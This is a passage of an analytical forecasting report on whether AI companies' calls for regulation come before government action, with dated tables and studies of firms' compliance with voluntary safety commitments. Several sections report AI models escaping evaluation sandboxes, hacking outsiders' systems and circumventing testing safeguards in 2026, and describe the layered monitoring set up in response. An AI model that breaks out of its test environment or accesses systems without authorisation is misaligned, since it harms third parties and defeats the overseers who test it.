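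The replies to the November statements by Amodei and OpenAI's leaders came from academics who advise the state. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who runs a government-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace of development. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was more cautious, warning that developers might not know in advance that a model would exceed the limits they had set.

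Gao and Gong partly agree with Amodei. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their design or change their own objectives, which would cover some of the behaviour that worries Amodei. Gong proposed regulating AI like civil aviation, the same comparison Amodei made in June. Gao and Gong differ from Amodei most over whether to slow a model's development before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

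Leaders of Chinese companies have talked about safety, but in general terms. Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for security studies, reported in September that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Zhipu's Tang had both discussed artificial general intelligence in public and emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Neither is known to have endorsed pacing. In January, figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu were worried about having fewer resources than their American rivals, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). By June, DeepSeek hoped to at least double every department, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026).

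Companies' silence in the autumn is weak evidence that they oppose a slowdown. Once the foreign ministry had answered, an executive who spoke could only repeat the official reply or contradict it, and contradicting it would have been risky for any company, whatever its leaders thought.

### What developers do with their models

Because Chinese companies' statements are so constrained, their technical decisions, such as publishing safety tests, may be better signals. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published a framework for managing severe risks and the results of tests on frontier models. But the laboratory is state-backed, so its framework reflects the state's interests at least as much as those of private developers.

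CAICT also invites companies to have their models assessed. In 2026 it scheduled the tests for June and July and planned to publish the results and issue certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company has reason to take part if it expects customers or officials to ask for a certificate, so participation is not a sign of special concern about safety. The choice of tests, which in 2026 included the security abilities of coding models, is more informative because it indicates which risks the ministry's experts consider measurable and might later write into standards.

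Internal spending could rise when a company expects a rule, as DuPont's research budget did. Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department. If Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance, as the Asia Society found, the new department may mean that ByteDance expects more requirements. It could equally be a response to the summer's hacking incidents.

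Chinese developers publish weights so often that one more release is almost no evidence of anything, but a delay is more informative. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages beginning by early September, and the weights were public by 22 October, around the time of the draft export rules. The company may have wanted time for safety checks or been waiting to learn what the ministries would allow. If several developers with different business models began to hold back weights in the same month, private instructions from officials would be a likely explanation.

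Moonshot went further on 24 October. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported that the company had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before publishing the model's weights. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the simulated tasks used to train the model. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these precautions.

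The precaution was limited. Moonshot says the model is still better at attacking software than its predecessor, and anyone who downloads the weights can train it further on the missing material. According to a summary of the Reuters article by InternetUA, a Ukrainian site, Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capability. That standard depends on what other developers have already released. If a competitor published a model that was better at hacking, Moonshot could release a stronger one too without breaking its rule.

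Moonshot's announcement came about a week after the ministries' draft, which singled out the same abilities. A week is too short to filter training data, retrain a model with trillions of parameters and compare two versions, so the company must have decided earlier. It may have acted on its own, or it may have known what was coming, since officials had been talking to companies since at least July. Either way, the filtering could have given outsiders an early clue to which abilities the state would restrict, but the public learned of it only after the draft.

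### Do companies follow or shape policy?

The table shows which side acted first in public on each subject.

| Subject | State's first public step | Companies' first public step | Who came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Zhipu at Seoul, May 2024 | State |
| Developers' safety pledges | Industry alliance's commitments, December 2024 | Zhipu at Seoul, May 2024 | Company |
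| International body | Xi's initiative, October 2023 | None known | State |
| Export limits on models | Talks reported 7 July 2026 | Tang's memo, reported 12 July 2026 | State |
| Reply to calls for pacing | Foreign ministry, 14 September 2026 | None known | State |
| Cyberattack ability | Draft rules, October 2026 | Moonshot, 24 October 2026 | State in public, unclear in private |

On this record, company statements add almost nothing to official ones. The one clear exception is a pledge that Zhipu did not fulfil.

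Technical experts may also shape policy before it becomes public, in which case the table would not show their influence. In May 2026 a guest on ChinaTalk, a podcast about Chinese technology, said in the episode *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that various groups in China had raised AI safety issues and gained some traction with the leadership, which had not yet made up its mind. Experts also built the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, with state backing. Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025. But the Carnegie Endowment judged that the government supported it mainly to take part in global discussions, and Geopolitechs thought that many academic debates had little effect on policy.

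The people in these examples are mostly university and think-tank researchers, not employees of frontier developers, so forecasters should probably pay more attention to them than to companies' announcements. For instance, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by Chinese and Western researchers on 24 November 2026, proposes combining human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of computing infrastructure so that the two countries can check each other's safety commitments. It acknowledges that some of these methods are immature. If Chinese negotiators later adopt one of these approaches in the AI talks with Washington that began in 2026, the paper will have been an earlier clue than anything DeepSeek or Alibaba has said.

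The final export rules could help show how much private influence companies have. If the list drops restrictions that would burden Zhipu or Moonshot and keeps those that would affect them little, companies probably had some say in it. If the ministries tighten the list despite the companies' interest in open weights, the July meetings were more likely meant to inform companies than to consult them.

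## Which moved first, companies or governments

Chinese developers almost never take a public position before their government does, while American developers speak more freely. Since 2023, governments have acted on AI often enough to compare the dates of their actions with the dates of company requests. The table below pairs 20 government actions with the closest known request from an AI company.

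### Scoring an act

For each act, this section compares the date of the government's first public step towards it, such as a proposal or a meeting, with the date a company publicly asked for something similar. Using the date of the final vote instead could credit companies with laws that officials had already spent years drafting.

A company leads if it asks for an act up to six months before the government's first step toward it and no shared event explains both. It lags if it asks after that first step. An act counts as common cause if an outside event moved both sides and the government would probably have acted anyway. It counts as no link if no company asked for it, or if the government did the opposite of what companies wanted or only repeated a position it already held.

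Declarations, accords and plans without penalties count as voluntary. Laws count as binding, as do votes, proposals and orders that would create, weaken or remove a legal duty.

| Government | Act | Government's first public step | Closest company request | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, in force August 2024 | Commission proposal, April 2021 | OpenAI's meeting with officials, June 2022 | Binding | Lag |
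| EU, Britain, US and others | Signing of the Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | EU negotiating mandate, November 2022 | OpenAI's call for an international authority, 22 May 2023 | Binding | Lag |
| China | Rules on generative AI, July 2023 | Draft, April 2023 | None known | Binding | No link |
| US | Voluntary commitments from seven companies, 21 July 2023 | White House meeting with executives, 4 May 2023 | Altman's testimony, 16 May 2023 | Voluntary | Lag |
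| US | Order to report safety tests, 30 October 2023 | Announcement, 21 July 2023 | Altman's testimony, 16 May 2023 | Binding | Common cause |
| Britain | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Announcement, 7 June 2023 | OpenAI's call for an international authority, 22 May 2023 | Voluntary | Lead |
| UN secretary-general | Support for an AI agency, 12 June 2023 | Same day | OpenAI's call for an international authority, 22 May 2023 | Voluntary | Lead |
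| US | Repeal of the 2023 order, 20 January 2025 | Republican platform, July 2024 | OpenAI's voluntary plan, 13 March 2025 | Binding, removed | Lag |
| US | House vote to block state AI laws, 22 May 2025 | Committee text, 11 May 2025 | OpenAI and Google on preemption, March 2025 | Binding, weakened | Lead |
| US | AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | Order to write it, 23 January 2025 | OpenAI and Google, March 2025 | Voluntary | Lag |
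| California | SB 53, 29 September 2025 | Governor's expert group, September 2024 | Anthropic on enforced transparency, February 2025 | Binding | Lag |
| EU | Proposal to delay high-risk rules, 19 November 2025 | Same day | European companies' letter, 3 July 2025 | Binding, weakened | Lead |
| 20 countries and the European Commission | Call for control of frontier models, 21 September 2026 | Same day | OpenAI and Anthropic, 9 and 12 September 2026 | Voluntary | Common cause |
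| US | Rejection of global AI rules, 22 September 2026 | Same day | OpenAI's call for global standards, 21 September 2026 | Voluntary | No link |
| Britain | Plan for G20 standards, 23 September 2026 | Same day | Anthropic's call for pacing, 12 September 2026 | Voluntary | Lead |
| US | Incident channel with China, September 2026 | Summit with Xi, 24 September 2026 | Anthropic on talks with China, 12 September 2026 | Voluntary | Common cause |
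| China | Incident channel with the US, September 2026 | Summit with Trump, 24 September 2026 | None known | Voluntary | No link |
| US | White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Talks on voluntary standards, July 2026 | Hassabis's plan, 14 July 2026 | Voluntary | Common cause |
| France and eight others | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Security Council session, 23 September 2026 | Altman and Amodei at that session | Voluntary | Common cause |
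| UN secretary-general | One-year request, 23 November 2026 | Similar appeals since 2023 | Altman and Amodei, 23 September 2026 | Voluntary | No link |

### 2023: the spring appeals and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI asked for a licensing agency and an international authority in May 2023, more than five months before governments met at Bletchley. But European institutions were already working on two sets of binding rules. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Council of Europe's drafting committee had started work in 2022.

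The White House also moved before Altman did. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 12 days before he testified. In July seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on safety testing, and officials announced that they were drafting an executive order. President Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, a much lighter duty than the licence Altman had requested. His testimony five months earlier had shown officials that the best-known AI company would not fight them. But ChatGPT had already alarmed Congress and the White House, so the order counts as common cause.

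ChatGPT's release doesn't explain why Britain changed its position on AI. On 29 March 2023, four months after the release, the British government published a policy paper that proposed no new AI regulator. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street, and two weeks later he announced the summit. The companies' warnings are a plausible reason for the change, but others were also warning about AI. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had left Google at the start of May to speak freely about its dangers.

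The companies' influence is easiest to trace at the UN. On 12 June 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea OpenAI had published three weeks earlier. He added that only member states could create one, and they haven't. In 2025 the General Assembly instead created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which inspects companies. Guterres says the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

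### 2024 and 2025: softer requests and a new president

Companies shifted toward asking for weaker AI rules in two stages, the first before the US administration changed. In the summer of 2024, months before the election, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 and Anthropic asked legislators to soften it.

The bigger change came in March 2025, when OpenAI asked Washington for a purely voluntary partnership. By then the new administration had already shown that it wanted lighter AI regulation. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so on his first day. Three days later he ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan. When they invited suggestions in February, the officials said they wanted to keep burdensome requirements from hampering AI companies. At the Paris summit the same month, the US and Britain declined to sign the declaration,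 and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation.

OpenAI's proposal came eight months after the campaign promise, seven weeks after the repeal and a month after the Paris summit. Anyone following the new president would have learned almost nothing from it about where federal policy was going.

OpenAI's March 2025 proposals came four months before the US AI Action Plan, and some policy details may have started with the companies. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact in government, as OpenAI's Chris Lehane had suggested in March. A company can follow a government's general direction and still influence how officials carry it out.

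Companies moved first in two cases from 2025, and both of their requests would have loosened binding rules. OpenAI and Google asked the White House to override state AI laws two months before the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on such laws. The requests were a useful warning of the House vote but a poor guide to the final outcome, because the Senate rejected the moratorium.

On 3 July more than 40 European companies, including the French developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to postpone the AI Act's main remaining rules for two years. A spokesperson promptly ruled out a pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses. The companies' letter had been a better guide to what the Commission would do than the official reply. However, the EU's technology commissioner had already declined in June to rule out a delay, so the letter wasn't the first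 hint.

Whether companies or the government moved first on California's SB 53 depends heavily on which dates are compared. Governor Newsom set up a group of experts on AI rules in September 2024, on the day he vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic called for enforced transparency about five months later, so by this measure the state moved first.

### June 2026: an American-led coalition

On 17 June 2026 Amodei and Hassabis addressed heads of government at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) cites reports that Amodei wanted countries to cooperate, without China, on access to frontier models and chip trade. The executives proposed that the US lead, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the US could play a leading role in setting standards. Altman, also there, pitched his international standards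 forum.

The US government had moved first here too. Only days before Amodei asked for agreed rules on access, it had forced Anthropic to shut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable. The directive probably made it harder to win support for the coalition because, as PYMNTS notes, it deepened European and Canadian fears of an American "kill switch" over technology they depend on.

By early December no government had set up such a coalition. The six-month window for counting the appeal as a lead closes on 17 December.

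### The summer's incidents

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, other developers disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has found four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered outsiders' systems without authorisation. Meta also reported a testing incident.

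Several companies with conflicting interests then changed position within weeks of each other, as one would expect after a shared shock. OpenAI's request for mandatory rules and Amodei's call for pacing came three days apart in September. Later in the autumn, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said "there is no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen. Meta was the exception and still opposed a fixed government review.

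Governments with little connection to the companies also moved. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September with signatures from leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included Kenya, Latvia and Moldova, none of which is home to a frontier developer, and Kazakhstan, which had joined China's new AI organisation in July. The US, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

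The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access". They also cited warnings from scientists and executives, so companies' statements had reached them. But Amodei's essay was only nine days old, and 20 governments rarely agree on a text that quickly, so the incidents probably mattered more.

The leaders also asked for more than OpenAI did on the same day. They wanted mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. OpenAI asked for shared technical standards. The roles were almost reversed in 2023, when OpenAI proposed inspectors while most governments were still preparing for their first summit.

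The diplomatic calendar may also explain the timing. World leaders meet at the UN every September, and governments and companies both like to make announcements there. The incidents explain the content of the appeals better than they explain why the appeals appeared that week.

### The Security Council and the White House, September 2026

France convened a Security Council session on AI on 23 September, so the executives who spoke there were answering a government's invitation. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for international standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing those reports. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted common tests, stronger verification and an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue,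 whose company Hugging Face had been the target in July, also spoke.

The day before the session, Trump had already told the General Assembly that the US "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. At the session, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure. He preferred that countries build their own expertise and share best practices. The executives' requests therefore did not help to predict US policy, and making them carried little risk, since the US can veto a Security Council resolution. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since their first calls to pace frontier AI development.

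China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, but he also warned against a technological clique and urged countries to promote open-source models. An American-led coalition like the one Amodei had described in June would be hard to reconcile with his position.

Britain's response is the best evidence of company influence in 2026. The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the technology leaders were saying disaster prevention could not be left to them, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Because of his words, this counts as a case of companies moving first, although he had seen the same incidents as everyone else.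 Andy Burnham's November proposal for a Manchester Compact developed the plan. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain would need both the US and China to agree.

Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. The two governments established a dialogue on AI risks and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Amodei had called for talks with China 12 days earlier, but officials were already talking. The fact sheet said the "next exchange" would take place by November, and the Chinese account, covered in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), described continuing an existing dialogue. The incident channel is a natural response to the summer's incidents, regardless of what Amodei wrote, so it scores as common cause for the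 US. No Chinese company is known to have asked for it.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, that agreement did not appear in any written statement, so the meeting has no score in the table.

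Five days after the Washington summit, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord has four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team checks this monitoring, as does an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

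Large listed companies have similar arrangements for their accounts, with managers' controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a board committee. But the law requires the outside audit, companies must publish the auditor's opinion, and a regulator supervises the auditors. Although Trump called the accord "morally binding", its signatories face no penalty, appear free to choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) pointed out.

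The signatories left open the possibility of making these measures law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks's reading fits the administration's record better, and his side decides whether the president signs a bill.

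Companies and officials negotiated the accord together, so it is hard to tell which moved first. The administration was already discussing voluntary standards in July, the month Hassabis published his plan. The clause on hacking clearly responds to the summer's incidents, so the accord counts as a case of common cause, in which the same events prompted both sides to act.

### Paris, Bridgetown and the one-year request

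On 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and better ways to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. They agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to decline. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

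Sources differ on the number of signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch list is the better record because it comes from a signatory. Both lists include OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, Meta, the US or China. Bessent took part in the discussion but the US did not sign, so the American companies' signatures again did not indicate their government's position.

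Governments' earlier acts were a better guide. Five of the nine countries on the Dutch list (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had signed the September call for control. They were 25% of the call's 20 countries. Of the other 173 UN members, four, or about 2%, signed in Paris. Countries that had signed in September were therefore roughly eleven times as likely to sign in November. Some of that gap reflects who was invited, but two of the other four were France, the host, and Britain, which had announced its G20 plan seven weeks before.

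Guterres made his own request two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

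Altman and Amodei had made similar requests to the Security Council two months earlier. But Guterres has backed international oversight of AI since 2023 and would almost certainly have asked again without them. Governments also have a poor record of meeting his deadlines. In July 2023 he asked them to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but on 24 November 2026 he was still urging them to start negotiations. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the AI framework.

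### The scores for each government

| Government | Voluntary acts | Binding acts |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | 2 lag, 2 common cause, 1 no link | 1 lead, 1 lag, 1 common cause |
| EU | None scored | 1 lead, 1 lag |
| Britain | 2 lead | None scored |
| China | 1 no link | 1 no link |
| California | None scored | 1 lag |
| UN secretary-general | 1 lead, 1 no link | None scored |
| Several governments jointly | 2 common cause | 1 lag |
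| Total | 3 lead, 2 lag, 4 common cause, 3 no link | 2 lead, 4 lag, 1 common cause, 1 no link |

Companies moved before governments on 5 of the 20 acts. Three of those five were voluntary. Two of the three were British, and the third was a statement by an official who can't make binding rules. Britain has hosted one AI summit and proposed another agreement, but neither has led to a British law on frontier models. Its government may be unusually ready to listen to AI companies, partly because Google DeepMind is based in London.

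In both cases where companies moved first and a binding act followed, they were asking for looser rules. None of the five acts that created binding duties followed a company's lead. One likely reason is that a legislature can drop or delay a rule within months but takes years to write one, so companies have more time to react to a new rule than to anticipate it.

### Few cases, and the choice of window

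Twenty acts are a small sample. If they were independent, 5 leads in 20 would be compatible with a true lead rate of about 11% to 47%. For acts that create binding duties, finding no leads in five cases is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. The acts are also not independent, since eight fall within nine weeks in the autumn of 2026 and the two leads from 2023 both follow the same OpenAI essay.

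The scores also depend on judgment, especially about common causes. Scoring by date alone would turn most of the five common-cause acts into leads, which could raise the number of leads to as many as ten. Britain's G20 plan could instead change from a lead to a common-cause act, because Miliband had the same incidents in mind as the leaders who signed the September call.

With a one-month window, only the three voluntary leads would remain, and the binding ones would drop out. The gap between request and first step was 11 days for Britain's G20 plan, 16 days for Bletchley and 21 days for Guterres's support for an agency, but 59 days for the House vote and 139 days for the EU delay.

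A one-year window would add at least one more act that loosened binding rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, nine months after OpenAI and Google had asked him to override them. The result for SB 53 also depends on the starting date. Senator Scott Wiener added the bill's transparency rules in July 2025, five months after Anthropic's request, and counting from that amendment would show California leading rather than lagging.

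Starting from government acts also leaves out company requests that have not been met. No government has created the licensing agency that Altman proposed in May 2023. The US still does not require the pre-release tests that Amodei wanted that July, and nobody has built the international laboratory that Hassabis suggested that October.

Extending the window to four years would change the result for one of these early requests. In May 2023, OpenAI described an authority resembling the institution that 20 governments proposed exploring 40 months later, in September 2026. OpenAI would then count as having led all 20, even though it had stopped asking for inspectors by the time they signed.

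## How much weight a company's statement deserves in a forecast

An AI company's call for international rules is a reason to make only a small change to a forecast of what governments will do, because companies moved first in only a quarter of the dated cases. Companies have also kept their earlier promises only in part, and a company with that record gives up little by making another. Researchers have checked two sets of promises to governments, and the first promises in a newer set fall due at the end of December 2026.

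### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

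The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect, but no agency was responsible for checking that they did. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose models were less advanced could sign without taking on any obligations. In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

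Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They answered all 30 for each of the 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point for each yes.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple came last at 13%. The companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

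Eleven companies scored zero on their promise to protect model weights. Of the five that earned points, the best three met two of the three criteria, so the other two must have met only one each. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits its other figures.

These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guarded its weights carefully and published nothing about it would score zero, though it might have good security reasons for its silence. In other cases the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

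The study also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's existing practices already matched the commitments more closely. If so, some of the 53% reflects what companies would have done anyway.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The promises that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check, because each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became "intolerable", and outsiders should be able to assess whether a model had crossed them. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also records a promise to publicly explain any later changes of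 approach.

The number of signatories later grew from 16 to 20. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that 12 of them had published a framework and six had not, including Mistral and Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published related material that did not cover severe risks from frontier models. When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, found that most of the original signatories had missed at least one part of the promise. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which METR lists as having a framework, so publishing a document did not necessarily satisfy the whole commitment.

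Four developers had agreed at the earlier Bletchley summit to let the British government's AI institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet done so almost six months later.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what the 12 published frameworks committed companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Nuclear power had decades to develop its methods, so low scores by that standard aren't surprising. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more without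 inventing new practices.

Vague wording caused much of the problem. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and were unclear about who could make them. Several measured a model's risk relative to competitors' models, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks. Two months after the study came out, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause development.

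These weak promises foreshadowed law in some places. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". The EU's Code of Practice asked for similar frameworks 14 months later, and California's SB 53 required them two months after that. The US federal government has passed no such law. The Seoul text therefore indicated fairly well what a later law might contain, but it was little help in predicting which government would pass one.

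SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and commitments worded as "may consider" are very hard to break.

### The September 2026 accord so far

The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 had no deadlines at first. Its oversight task force began work in October with a 120-day clock and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines.

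By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. That wording is weaker than for the other steps, and a company could miss the date without breaking its commitment.

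No deadline has passed yet, so nobody can score compliance. The early deadlines will also be easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor on 31 December and give it little to examine, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no date by which to finish. If all six companies meet every deadline, a forecaster will learn only that they can complete administrative steps on time. Failing to hire an auditor on time would be more informative because the step is so easy.

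### Scoring a statement

In the compliance studies, companies most often kept promises that cost them little or made them money, and they used vague wording to leave themselves room to act differently later. A forecaster can therefore give each new statement three scores from 0 to 2, for how binding its request is, how specific the request is, and how much the company has already given up to back it.

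| Score | Binding | Specific | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Voluntary, or no enforcer named | A general principle | Nothing given up |
| 1 | Legal duties, but no power to stop a model | Named measures without numbers | A small sacrifice already made |
| 2 | An authority could block training or release | Numbers or wording that a bill could copy | A large sacrifice already made |

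Four statements from the week of 30 November 2026 make a good test: Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman's essay, Hassabis's endorsement of the British prime minister's pact, and an interview with Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman.

| Statement | Binding | Specific | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Amodei's essay | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 4 to 6 |
| OpenAI, Altman and Brockman's essay | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 to 3 |
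| Google DeepMind, Hassabis's endorsement | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Microsoft, Suleyman's interview | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 to 3 |

Two careful coders could disagree about seven of the twelve scores. Amodei specified how long his proposed wait would last, which a bill could copy, but he didn't define the capabilities that would trigger it. Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks but continued smaller-scale research, so coders might disagree about whether the sacrifice was large or small.

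Altman and Brockman argued that all laboratories need the same rules. One person coding that statement might infer that they wanted a law, while another might score it zero because it named no enforcer. OpenAI says it paused some training in September at real cost, but it may have needed to pause anyway to fix its security.

The scores for Hassabis and Suleyman depend on how much a coder reads into a short remark. Hassabis said little himself, but the pact he endorsed contains four guardrails. Suleyman asked only for "regulation", but Pielemeier and colleagues note that Microsoft's 2023 policy paper proposed a regulator that would license powerful models and the data centres that train them. A coder who treats that paper as still in force would give Microsoft higher scores for both "binding" and "specific".

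A rule that coders score only the speaker's own words would settle the three disagreements about Hassabis and Suleyman, leaving four of the twelve scores in doubt. Some disagreement is normal even with simpler questions. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two of the coders separately scored every company, and at first they agreed on 363 of the 480 yes-or-no scores (75.6%). Two people answering by coin toss would have agreed on about 240.

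The coders would still agree that Anthropic's statement ranks first and that Hassabis's ranks last or tied for last. But they shouldn't turn the totals into probabilities, because a high total means that a company has asked for something definite and is probably sincere, not that a government will agree. Anthropic would very likely have published its essay whatever Congress planned to do.

### An illustrative update

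As an illustration, a forecaster might start with a 5% probability, or prior, that the US will accept a binding international limit on AI within a year. The prior is low because President Trump rejected global AI rules in September. A week later, he said of the companies in his accord, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

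Suppose a company calls for international limits, and it would be twice as likely to do so if the US were about to accept one. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the forecaster multiplies the odds by 2:

prior odds = 5 / 95 = 1 / 19
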